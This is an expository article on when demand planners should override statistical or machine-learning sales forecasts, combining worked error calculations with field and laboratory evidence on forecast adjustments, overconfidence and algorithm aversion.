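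The best adjustment for the single customer with a 40% chance of ordering depends on whether error is measured as absolute or squared. Squared error counts a miss of 20 units as four times as bad as a miss of 10, so it suits a company for which one large miss does more damage than several small ones. Under squared error, the best adjustment is to add 0.4 × 30 = 12 units, which reduces the expected squared error from 360 to 216.

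### The best weight on a noisy hunch

Squared error also makes it possible to work out how far to trust a hunch about the size of a gap. Suppose the gap between sales and the system forecast averages zero and has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 10 units. The planner senses the gap but gets it wrong by some random amount, the noise, which also averages zero and has a standard deviation of 15. If the company applies a fraction w of each hunch, the remaining error is (1 − w) × gap − w × noise. As long as the noise is unrelated to the gap, the average square of this error is

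mean squared error = (1 − w)² × gap variance + w² × noise variance

where a variance is the square of a standard deviation, here 100 and 225. Increasing w removes more of the gap but lets in more of the noise. Calculus puts the minimum where (1 − w) × gap variance equals w × noise variance, which gives

best w = gap variance / (gap variance + noise variance)

In this case the best weight is 100/325, or about 31%. A planner who wants to go from 100 to 130 should get 109.

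| Share of the hunch applied | Error left from the gap | Error added by noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 31% (the best weight) | 48 | 21 | 69 |
| Half | 25 | 56 | 81 |
| All | 0 | 225 | 225 |

The full hunch is much worse than no adjustment, although it contains real information. Half of it is better than none, because halving keeps three quarters of the benefit and adds only a quarter of the noise variance. With a gap of this size, halving the hunch beats both ignoring it and applying it in full whenever the noise has a standard deviation between about 5.8 and 17.3 units. That range is wide, so halving is a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't know how noisy its planners' adjustments are. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, found that combining a model with a manager's intuition beat either one alone in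 five business settings.

Treating the planner and the software as two forecasters gives the same weights. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* describes every forecast as a noisy estimate of the truth and converts the noise levels into weights, with the caution that this is hard to do literally in practice. If each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of their errors, the planner again gets 31% and the software 69%.

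Halving the adjustment works poorly for a real broken leg, because the noise is close to zero and so the best weight is close to 1. Moving only halfway from 0.90 towards zero would still give the professor a 45% chance of going to the cinema.

A single weight therefore wastes information when hunches differ in quality. Suppose half of a planner's hunches come from a phone call with the customer and have a noise of 5 units, while the other half are guesses with a noise of 20. The best weights for the two kinds of hunch are 80% and 20%, which together reduce the mean squared error to 50. The best single weight, 32%, reduces it only to 68. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people tend to use a single weight, averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportion whether or not they know something useful.

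A planner who forecasts total sales has to estimate both the ordinary level, which the software already forecasts well, and the effect of a promotion, so the forecast contains noise from both estimates. If the two estimates have independent errors of 12 and 9 units, the total noise is 15, as in the table. If the planner estimates only the promotion effect, the noise is 9 and the best weight brings the mean squared error down to 45. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves that, when human judgment has random error, asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a whole forecast.

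### Where the hunch model breaks down

The model assumes that planners are not biased, but many are. If the planner's hunches are 10 units too high on average, applying half of each hunch gives a mean squared error of 106, which is worse than ignoring the planner. The company should subtract the average bias before weighting the hunches.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption. A planner and the software often look at the same sales history, and an odd month can mislead both. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move in step. The best weight on the planner then falls from 31% to 14%, which gives a mean squared error of 96, while halving gives 119. At a correlation of two thirds, the planner adds nothing. People may not allow for this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker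 who imperfectly combines private information with an AI system's recommendation, and one failing it considers is neglect of the correlation between the two.

The model also assumes that the hunch contains the gap. Dawes and colleagues describe research that splits clinicians' judgments into a random part, a part that a weighted sum of the recorded facts can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. Only the weighted-sum part was related to outcomes. If a planner's hunches resemble the remainder, they are all noise, the best weight is zero, and applying half of each hunch raises the mean squared error from 100 to 156. However, the clinicians were judging from coded data, so the research is weak evidence about people who have private information.

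A company can estimate the best weight from its own records by plotting past gaps against past hunches and taking the slope of the fitted line, but few planners have a long enough record for a reliable slope. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1980 analysis by the statistician Donald Rubin of a similar problem at 82 law schools, each of which needed its own weights for college grades and admission test scores. Weights pulled part of the way from each school's own towards the average across schools generally predicted new students' performance better than either the school's own weights or the average. The same method should suit planners with short records.

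### When errors have unequal costs

All of these conditions change if one kind of mistake costs more than another. In the first example the reviewer gained 9 correct predictions and lost 29.7, so her overrides are worthwhile if missing a real exception is more than 3.3 times as costly as an ordinary error. A parole board could likewise justify acting on the first psychiatrist's warnings, only 30% of which were right, if it thought a missed violation more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. (A veto needs a condition of its own because its value also depends on the default.)

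For numerical forecasts, suppose that each unit short costs three times as much as each unit left over, and that the company stocks exactly what it forecasts. If the system forecasts 100 and sales are 120, the shortage costs as much as 60 surplus units, so the planner could raise the forecast to 180 before making matters worse. The limit on an upward adjustment in the right direction is therefore four times the gap between the system forecast and sales, instead of twice, and the limit on a downward one falls to one and a third times the gap. The break-even probability for adding the full 30 units falls from 50% to 25%, so the 40% chance of an extra order now justifies adding them.

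This is a reason to stock more, but seldom a reason to override particular forecasts. If shortages always cost three times as much, the software can add a margin to every order. In the hunch example, if errors follow a bell curve, the margin is about 5.6 units added to the best-weighted forecast, and the weight stays at 31%.

Petropoulos and colleagues considered whether the large failures in their data could be explained by planners treating a drug shortage as more serious than excess stock. They thought this unlikely because the planners often lowered forecasts, and a steady difference in seriousness should lead to steady, moderate increases rather than an occasional very large change.

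## Evidence from demand planning on which adjustments help

Demand planners usually improve a forecast when they lower it and often make it worse when they raise it. The best-known evidence comes from the retailer and three manufacturers in a 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues, and covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 SKUs (stock keeping units, the individual products a company tracks). The published version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), found that planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies, but that increases and cuts had very different effects.

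### Increases and cuts at four companies

The working paper scores forecasts one month ahead at the manufacturers and one week ahead at the retailer. It leaves out products with sales or system forecasts below 10 units and drops the most extreme 2% of errors before taking means. These are its results for the forecasts that planners changed, as percentages of actual sales:

| Forecasts changed | Mean error, system | Mean error, final | Median error, system | Median error, final |
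|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised (4,013) | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered (3,392) | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised (3,049) | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered (2,409) | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Cuts reduced both the mean and the median error at both kinds of company. The manufacturers' increases are harder to judge because they raised the mean error by more than 10 points but lowered the median by nearly 3. A minority of increases evidently made forecasts much worse, while many others made them slightly better. Percentage errors also exaggerate the harm from increases. On the fairer measure that Davydenko and Fildes applied to the household products maker, increases slightly improved accuracy overall.

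Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that planners' changes, including both increases and cuts, lowered the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points. They add that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned increases and kept the cuts, but that figure seems to cover only the lowered forecasts. Across all the forecasts the planners changed, the working paper's numbers imply a gain of about 9 points. This is still much better than 3.6, although a company that never raised a forecast would be poorly prepared for every promotion.

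Many of the retailer's disastrous-looking increases weren't really forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to avoid running out. Nobody at the company had defined what the number meant or worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, so other managers could easily mistake 550 for expected sales. The error figures are therefore a poor measure of how well these planners could predict demand. Whether the extra stock was worth buying depends on its effect on profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a spare parts chain in which letting merchants change the inputs to a stock algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

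### Why increases do worse

A change can go in the wrong direction, or in the right direction but too far. The working paper counts how often each happened.

| Forecasts changed | Right direction, stopped short of sales | Right direction, went past sales | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 17.0% | 32.4% | 50.6% |
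| Retailer, lowered | 46.3% | 33.2% | 20.5% |

Random guesses would go in the wrong direction about half the time. The manufacturers' planners clearly did better than that, and so did the retailer's planners when they cut forecasts. When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, they did no better than chance, as one would expect if they made many of those increases to manage stock.

Adjustments in the wrong direction also hurt accuracy more when they were increases. At the manufacturers, raising a forecast that was already too high added 44 points to the percentage error on average, while lowering one that was already too low added 11. The bias in percentage errors accounts for some of this difference.

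Bad timing alone does not seem to explain the wrong increases. If a promotion's effect had only arrived a month late, a planner who raised the forecast again the next month would usually have been right, but at the manufacturers, 43% of the increases that followed a change in the wrong direction were also wrong.

Even when increases went in the right direction, they tended to be too large. When the manufacturers' planners raised system forecasts, the median error went from 9.8% below sales to 9.4% above. When they cut forecasts, it went from 14.0% above sales to 2.2% below. Increases about half as large would have been roughly right. Fildes and colleagues estimated that the best weight on the manufacturers' changes was 45% for increases and 99% for cuts.

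Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism. Planners estimating the effect of a promotion or a price cut may share the enthusiasm of the sales and marketing staff behind it, but they seem more realistic about bad news.

Optimism about particular pieces of good news fits the evidence on lowered forecasts better than a fear of shortages, which would lead planners to pad their forecasts. Fahimnia and colleagues do cite a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters thought that forecasting too low was the costlier mistake, and the pharmaceutical company in the four-company study preferred to forecast high. But planners who pad their forecasts should also be reluctant to cut them. The working paper reports some optimism in the cuts, which more often stopped short of actual sales than went past them. However, the manufacturers' lowered forecasts ended up above sales in only 46% of cases, so they had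 no general upward bias.

Part of the asymmetry can be explained without psychology, because a planner can't cut a forecast by more than 100% but can raise it by any amount. The manufacturers' average increase was 57.5% of the system forecast, while their average cut was 21.7%. The medians were much closer, at 20.2% and 13.8%, so a small number of very large increases account for much of the difference between the averages.

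Larger changes were also more often in the right direction. The working paper splits the changes at the median size for each company and direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 55% of the smaller half and 74% of the larger half went the right way. For cuts, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Small changes may be hedges based on doubtful information, or a way for planners to show that they are still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts presented early on, and approve later ones with less scrutiny as they tire.

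By the twice-the-gap rule, a small change in the right direction nearly always helps. But with 55% going the right way, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, and the main drawback is the time planners spend. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. The 2009 version reports that small changes often damaged accuracy. That isn't enough reason to forbid them, because in the working paper's simulation, banning the smaller half of all changes mostly made accuracy worse.

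Fildes and colleagues found that, for increases, the upward bias of the final forecast grew with the size of the adjustment. A large increase is therefore fairly good evidence that sales will exceed the system forecast, but poor evidence of how large the difference will be.

### What the pooled data add

Four companies are a small sample, and the differences between them were large. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes and colleagues, pooled 147,000 forecasts and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, a shorter article on six datasets by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), likewise reports that only about half of the adjusted forecasts became more accurate and less biased. Petropoulos and colleagues found a similar figure, 49%, at the pharmaceutical company they studied.

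The success rate varied greatly across the datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the pooled study, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy, presumably the share of products whose forecasts improved. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular company, which would do better to check its own records.

Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts, especially large ones, typically improved them. Fahimnia and colleagues report that planners raised over 56% of the forecasts, so the less reliable kind of change was also common. The findings of *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), a study built on two cases with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, are slightly more favorable to planners. It reports that planners were accurate in choosing the direction of a change and the size of a cut, and inaccurate only in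 the size of an increase.

Fildes and colleagues also looked at what led planners to change forecasts. They found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or barely predictive of future sales. This is the most damaging result for planners, because private information is the main justification for letting them change forecasts. It doesn't rule out the occasional broken leg, since a few well-founded changes could easily go unnoticed among thousands of routine ones.

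### Evidence more favourable to planners

Earlier field research found more benefit from planners' adjustments. Between 1986 and 1992, Mathews and Diamantopoulos published four studies of a single British healthcare company. According to Feddersen's summary, managers' changes made the forecasts more accurate overall but also introduced an optimistic bias. Large changes helped more often than small ones, and the managers were good at choosing inaccurate system forecasts to revise. According to the 2006 working paper, the improvements were sometimes only marginal.

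The manufacturers' planners also seem to have been good at choosing which forecasts to revise, which is a separate skill from revising them by the right amount. The system forecasts they left alone had a median error of 13.6%, compared with about 20% for those they changed. A planner with this skill could be useful just by flagging forecasts for review.

Other research suggests that the planner's knowledge has to be quite specific. In a 1988 study cited by Feddersen, Edmundson and colleagues compared practitioners who knew both the product and the industry with others who knew only the industry. Only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate. Armstrong and Collopy reviewed 47 studies in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* and concluded that combining judgment with statistics generally improves accuracy when experts have domain knowledge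 and there are significant trends. Their review covers several ways of combining the two, so it is only partly evidence for free adjustment.

Sanders and Ritzman (1992), whose study Feddersen also describes, compared experienced warehouse planners with students and a combination of statistical methods. The statistical forecast did about as well as the planners for products with steady sales, but the planners did better when sales were highly variable. In the four-company study, however, adjustments helped more when sales were less variable.

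These results may be compatible, because sales can vary for reasons that planners know about. Suppose a product sells 100 units in ordinary months and 200 in months with a promotion. Software that has only the sales history would treat these swings as noise, but a planner with the marketing calendar could easily predict them. If the same swings came from chance, the planner would have no advantage and might see patterns that weren't there. Sanders and Ritzman's planners also made their own forecasts, which is a different task from adjusting a statistical forecast.

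Evidence is mixed on whether planners improve forecasts for promotions, even though their adjustments should help most there. Promotions were the main reason for changing forecasts at every company in the four-company study except the pharmaceutical one. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Trapero and colleagues of a manufacturer whose managers could have improved promotion forecasts, but often made changes so large that overall accuracy suffered. In experiments by De Baets and Harvey (2020), people instead forecast too low during promotions and too high in normal periods. The results may differ because participants in an experiment have no marketing department pushing for higher forecasts.

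Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal note in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* that the information planners get about promotions from other departments often has no predictive value, or unknown predictive value. It may distract planners from the average effect of past promotions, which is usually a sensible starting point.

A model can learn that average. In 2015 Trapero and colleagues tested a statistical model that pooled data across products to predict the effects of promotions, including for products with little history. It beat both the experts and the existing statistical forecasts. De Baets and Harvey found that giving people a statistical forecast that already included promotion effects almost eliminated their biases and reduced random error by 20%. So planners get some of their credit for handling promotions because their software accounted for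 so little of the effect.

### Gains over a weak system forecast

Forecast value added depends on the forecast the planner starts from. Suppose a customer leaves and a product's monthly sales fall permanently from 100 units to 60. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1 on the latest sales would give forecasts of 96, 92 and 89 units for the next three months. A planner who cuts each forecast to 60 removes a total error of about 98 units. With a weight of 0.4, the forecasts would have been 84, 74 and 69, and the same planner would have removed an error of only about 47 units. A naive forecast, which repeats the latest month's sales, would also have been 60 each month, so the planner would have added no value compared with it.

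The four companies' software left plenty of room for this kind of gain because, according to the working paper, its forecasting methods were far from best practice and the companies hadn't tuned them. Planners had contributed to the problem. Fildes and Goodwin report that planners at one company never used sales data more than three years old, because "back then the trends were different", and that companies sometimes fitted statistical methods to only the last six months of data. Nobody seems to have tested whether discarding the older data helped.

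The retailer's cuts show how misleading value added can be. They reduced the mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but a no-change forecast, which repeats last week's sales, would have had an error of 24.5% on the same products. The no-change forecast also beat the system forecast for products whose forecasts planners raised and for those they left alone.

A better system would have caught other errors as well. In the working paper's tests of whether information already on file could predict the retailer's errors, the previous week's error was a strong predictor. For raised forecasts, a miss of 100 units one week was associated with a miss of about 57 units in the same direction the next, other things being equal. This could reflect slow software, or planners adding a safety margin every week.

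At the manufacturers, a weak baseline explains much less of the improvement from planners' adjustments. When planners lowered the system's forecasts, the mean error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for a no-change forecast. The median error fell from 20.7% to 15.7%, compared with 25.2% for the no-change forecast. The comparison with the no-change forecast is slightly unfair to the planners, because they had only provisional figures for the latest sales when they made their forecasts.

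A no-change forecast is still easy to beat, and a well-tuned model might have removed some of the same errors. The planners' changes helped most when they followed the latest movement in sales. These changes reduced the median error by 6.1 points after a rise and by 12.1 points after a fall, while changes against the latest movement made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that a special event had already begun to affect sales and continued into the next period. Alternatively, the software may have been slow to respond to the movement, in which case a planner could have improved the forecast without knowing about any event.

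Weak software also creates errors that people fail to correct. The manufacturers' planners left 3,174 software forecasts unadjusted. The median error of these forecasts was 13.6%, but the mean was 60.5%, compared with 37.5% for a no-change forecast. Most of them were fine, but a few were far too high, and the planners should have cut them. Studies of overrides rarely give much attention to such missed exceptions because there is no adjustment to score.

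Judging planners only by the manufacturers' cuts would be too generous to them, so the natural test is what happens when the system forecast improves.

### Planners against machine learning

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European grocery retailer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. This difference between increases and cuts matches earlier findings with less advanced models, but planners at the three manufacturers had improved accuracy on average.

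*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university of two of the researchers, reports that planners changed only about 5% of the forecasts and that about half of those changes were improvements. Making few changes therefore doesn't ensure that they help. Planners paid attention especially to price, freshness and discounts, and were more likely to step in when a product was expensive. These are sensible reasons to check a forecast, but they don't show that it is wrong. Planners also tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account, the double counting that Feddersen warns about.

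Planners did much better when they had information that was unavailable to the system. KLU gives local events and competitors' actions as examples, and puts the chance of improving the forecast in certain cases of this kind at more than 70%. This is well above the overall rate of 50%, but far below the near-certainty of a broken-leg case.

Better software may not be what eliminated the planners' advantage, because the two groups also had different forecasting tasks. The grocery planners forecast daily sales in single stores, where chance plays a large part, while the manufacturers' planners forecast monthly sales for whole products. To isolate the effect of the software, researchers would need to give the same planners a weak model and a strong one. All the grocery data are from 2019, so they can't show how planners would have done in the pandemic, when past sales suddenly became a poor guide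 to future sales.

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) found that the value of human involvement depends on the task. The researchers ran a field experiment on about 1,888 products with a multinational consumer goods supplier that sold through one of China's largest online retailers. They compared three arrangements, in which people only set up and trained the machine-learning system, intervened at the main steps of each prediction, or intervened at every step. The products compared were similar in turnover, price, segment and category.

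Human involvement helped most for forecasts far ahead with low uncertainty, and least for forecasts a short time ahead with high uncertainty. This is evidence against the common idea that people should take over when conditions become unpredictable. The pattern fits the grocery results reasonably well, since daily sales in a single store are noisy and are forecast only a short time ahead. It is harder to reconcile with Sanders and Ritzman's finding about highly variable products, unless the planners in their warehouse knew what was causing the variation.

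Machine learning has also done well on products with no sales history, where planners might seem hardest to replace. *Predictably Unpredictable?* covers seasonal products that are new each year. A model that learned from comparable past products reduced the error by 24% compared with purely human forecasts. The model also used the experts' forecasts as an input, so it still drew on their knowledge.

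Stronger models won't necessarily make planners intervene less. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers make larger adjustments after errors by an AI system than after those by a traditional model, even when the two perform identically.

Software is beginning to take over the adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a large language model to revise the statistical forecast within set limits, based on evidence such as planned promotions or special events. Until now, a promotion that appears only in an email or a marketing calendar has counted as the planner's private information. If a language model can read the same email, the planner needs other information to justify an override.

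## Why people see exceptions that are not there

People who know a proven rule, and are free to depart from it, usually do worse than if they had followed it every time. In the 1960s, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had judges tell neurosis from psychosis using only a patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. His rule, which adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and compares the result with a cutoff, was right for 70% of patients. The judges could use the rule or ignore it, and each would have done better by always following it.

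Leli and Filskov (1984) got a similar result with a rule for detecting intellectual decline caused by brain damage. The rule alone diagnosed 83% of patients correctly. Among clinicians who saw its result before deciding, inexperienced ones were correct for 68% of patients and experienced ones for 75%. Each override of a yes-or-no diagnosis either corrects an error or adds one, so even the experienced clinicians must have made 8 more wrong overrides than right ones per 100 patients. If they overrode the rule for 20 of those patients, for example, they were wrong about 14 and right about 6.

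The judges in these two studies had only the patients' test results, with no information comparable to a broken leg. The studies therefore show that people claim false exceptions, but not whether the same people would spot a real one. Some of the departures may have been inconsistency rather than claims of an exception. In *Man vs Model of Man*, Goldberg points out that a clinician lacks a machine's reliability and "has his days" of boredom, fatigue or illness. He imagines a clinician whose ratings of suicidal callers have a correlation of 0.40 with the callers' outcomes, and suggests that removing the inconsistency might raise it to 0.50. It would rise that much if the clinician's repeated ratings of the same callers had a correlation of 0.64.

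A study of baseball fans comes closer to testing people who have information the rule leaves out. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked participants which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 seasons. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team position, and the researchers told them that choosing the player from the highest-placed team usually works. Always following that rule would have given 14 correct answers, and both experts and novices averaged fewer. The experts were more confident than the novices but did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. They did worse even though, as Dawes and colleagues note, they were more likely to remember some of the winners.

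### Disagreeing with an equation

*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) provides the most detailed evidence. Participants played lawyers predicting whether potential jurors thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their own lives. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants knew each one's age, party, drinking habits, religious attendance and view of premarital sex. Some participants could also click a button to see an equation's prediction. They knew the equation had been right for 77% of the people used to build it. It was right for 74% of the new cases.

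In the first experiment, students with access to the equation got 65% right, compared with 61% or 62% for those without it. The students with access would have done better still by following the equation, or even by relying only on the juror's view of premarital sex, which would have got 70% right. They clicked the button on well under half of the trials.

Afterwards Sieck and Arkes asked the students how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation, and reminded them that each time either they or the equation had to be wrong. Students who had received no feedback thought they had been right 61% of the time, but the true figure was about 24%. Since the equation was wrong in 26% of cases, they would have done about as well by reversing randomly chosen predictions. Many of these disagreements weren't deliberate overrides, because the students often hadn't looked at the prediction,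 but they seem to have had no useful sense of when to trust themselves over the equation.

Professionals also fail to use helpful rules. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula for diagnosing acute heart disease that was highly accurate while an emergency department required doctors to use it. When use became voluntary, the doctors applied it to 2.8% of patients. One explanation they discuss is that a rule's advantage is visible only across many patients. If a rule is right for 87% of patients and a doctor for 74%, the doctor still can't tell whether the rule would do better for a particular patient.

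### Patterns in random variation

A planner looking at a sales graph has a further problem, because part of every graph is chance. Suppose monthly sales vary at random around 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. The best forecast is always 100, and its mean squared error is 100. If the planner moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the latest month's sales, the error becomes

mean squared error = 100 × (1 + w²)

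because the latest deviation is unrelated to the next one. Moving halfway raises the error to 125, and repeating the latest figure raises it to 200.

People make this mistake even when circumstances change suddenly, which is when human judgment is often said to be superior because the model no longer applies. In *Judgemental forecasting in times of change* (1993), O'Connor and colleagues found that people did significantly worse than simple statistical models, both around a break in the series and in the stable stretch after it. The study used ten series, with five different breaks and two levels of randomness. People changed their forecasts in response to random movements, especially in the noisier series. Feddersen adds that the participants, who were MBA and PhD students, were also slower than exponential smoothing to detect the real changes.

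The same people can react too much to noise and too little to a real change. Feddersen's review offers an explanation from Kremer and colleagues (2011), who found that people overweight recent observations and pay too little attention to how stable their environment is. They therefore overreact in stable environments and underreact in unstable ones.

People also underestimate how much variation is normal. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 350 MBA students forecast 18 series and gave a range of likely values for each. The randomness of a series affected their ranges too little, compared with ranges from a simple regression. If a planner's range for an erratic product is too narrow, ordinary months will keep falling outside it and seem to need an explanation.

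Some evidence favors human judgment in changing conditions, however. *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* (1991) reports that judgment was better than quantitative methods at estimating the size, start and length of temporary changes, while the methods did better when the pattern was constant. The data were real business series, so experts may have known what was causing the changes, whereas O'Connor's students had only the numbers.

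A good statistical forecast doesn't reliably stop people from trusting their own reading of a graph. In three experiments reported in *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (Lim and O'Connor, 1995), participants made a forecast, saw a statistical one and then revised their own. The experiments varied the reliability of the statistical forecasts and looked at different forms of feedback. Participants gave their own forecasts too much weight, and this tendency grew over time. Decision support did not improve their performance.

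Incentives may explain part of this. Feddersen notes that Lim and O'Connor used a winner-takes-all reward, which encourages extreme forecasts. Someone who copies the statistical forecast will be fairly accurate but is unlikely to come first, so participants who wanted the prize had a reason to depart from that forecast.

### When a real event is announced

An announced promotion gives the forecaster a legitimate reason to depart from a statistical forecast, at least in the month it affects. In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* (1999), Goodwin and Fildes studied series with a regular pattern that promotions or similar events occasionally disturbed. The statistical forecast improved people's judgment under some conditions, but they used it badly, changing it when it was highly reliable and ignoring it when it would have been an ideal starting point. Goodwin's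 *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) looks for ways to get people to use the statistical forecast better without forcing them to.

Ignoring the statistical forecast during a promotion is a subtler error than changing it in an ordinary month. People can be right that a case is exceptional, but the forecast is still mostly valid. If they discard it, they have to estimate ordinary sales as well as the promotion's effect, and they can lose much of the benefit of recognizing the exception.

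Rumours are harder to handle than announcements. In an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues (2011), which Feddersen describes, participants persistently acted on rumours that gave only the direction of a change and were right 62.5% of the time. Such a rumour is informative but justifies only a small adjustment. Suppose sales will end up 20 units above or below the system forecast. The adjustment that minimises mean squared error is 5 units in the rumoured direction, and any adjustment of more than 10 units is worse than none.

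People can learn to ignore bad rumours if the results are clear enough. Feddersen cites a 1998 experiment by Remus and colleagues in which business students made good use of correct rumours and quickly identified incorrect ones.

### Selective memory and missing feedback

Outside the laboratory, people who override forecasts seldom see their results so clearly. Dawes suggested that people remember unorthodox decisions that succeeded, partly because they tell those stories often, and forget the ones that failed. Suppose a clinician overrules a formula 100 times and is right 40 times. If he remembers all 40 successes but only 20 of the 60 failures, he will believe he is right two thirds of the time.

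Hindsight makes this worse, because once people know how a case turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Dawes and colleagues explain that after an outcome, an observer looks for its causes and usually finds some, such as a patient's quarrel with his family before a relapse. Many patients quarrel with their families and don't relapse, but the observer has no reason to look for them. It therefore seems to the observer that the quarrel could have predicted the relapse, and that the next family quarrel is grounds for an exception.

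Many professionals never learn how their predictions turned out, and even those who do can wrongly conclude that they predict well. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania that Dawes and colleagues describe, interviewers rated how well prisoners would do after release. The ratings predicted none of the outcomes in the following year, and the largest correlation was 0.06. Yet only about 25% of parolees failed, so an interviewer who expected everyone to succeed would have been right about three quarters of the time without any skill. Sieck and Arkes cite Einhorn and Hogarth's (1978) argument that confidence depends mostly on how often people get positive feedback, and nearly all interviewers in this setting would get plenty.

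Prompt and complete feedback did not solve the problem in the jurors experiment. One group learned each juror's real opinion for 120 consecutive cases, then did no better on the next 60 than students who had received no feedback. Sieck and Arkes discuss a possible reason. When cues are only loosely related to the outcome, even the best strategy often fails, and a person who changes strategy after each failure may abandon the best one. A planner can be similarly tempted to abandon a sound forecasting method when a forecast misses by 20 units.

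### Pressure from targets and colleagues

Apart from the optimism that inflates planners' increases, companies give their staff reasons to override a forecast other than improving its accuracy. Feddersen's review lists several that researchers have observed in sales and planning departments. In sandbagging, salespeople keep a forecast low so that they can easily beat the target based on it. In hedging, they raise it to make sure the company will have enough stock for their customers. In enforcing, managers hold the forecast at the company's target, although they expect to sell less.

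These people may adjust a forecast without believing that the month is exceptional, and company records may show the same kind of adjustment either way. It is therefore hard to tell from field data how often planners mistake noise for a real exception. The laboratory studies are useful because their participants had no sales targets and still made needless changes.

A planner may also adjust a forecast to look useful. Feddersen notes that adjustments can convey competence, especially where the company does little to track accuracy afterwards. At a pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin studied, managers changed forecasts partly to satisfy colleagues who wanted smooth-looking forecasts.

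*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) turns this motive into a formal model. Workers combine private information with an algorithm's signal. Skilled workers have better information than the algorithm, so they should sometimes depart from it, while unskilled workers have worse information and should always follow it. If everyone behaved this way, an override would be proof of skill. Unskilled workers would then have a reason to override too, giving up some accuracy to appear skilled. This result doesn't depend on bias or misperception, but the model doesn't show how common such behaviour is. It also predicts that overrides should become less attractive where managers can check who was right, because a bad override would then reveal a worker's lack of skill.

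### Reactions to a recent error

Seeing the model make a mistake is another common trigger. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they are more accurate than people. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), whose experiments popularized the term, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

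One reason may be that people hope for a perfect answer. Feddersen cites later experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in which people cared less about each additional unit of error as errors grew, and so preferred variable human judgment to a steadier and more accurate algorithm. For example, suppose an algorithm always misses by 10 units, while a planner is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 units the other half. The planner's average miss is larger, at 12.5 units. But someone who thinks a miss of 25 is hardly worse than a miss of 10 would find the planner's even chance of being exactly right attractive.

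People also react differently to a forecast when it comes from AI. A study by McKinley, Brau, Aloysius and Rossiter Hofer combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 field observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. The AI label had no significant effect of its own in the laboratory, but planners at the retailer made significantly larger adjustments to the AI forecasts. In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI.

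The stronger reaction to poor performance is the more secure result because it appeared in both settings. The larger adjustments in the field are harder to interpret because the retailer changed its system as well as the label. Planners may have been wary of unfamiliar software or noticed different kinds of error.

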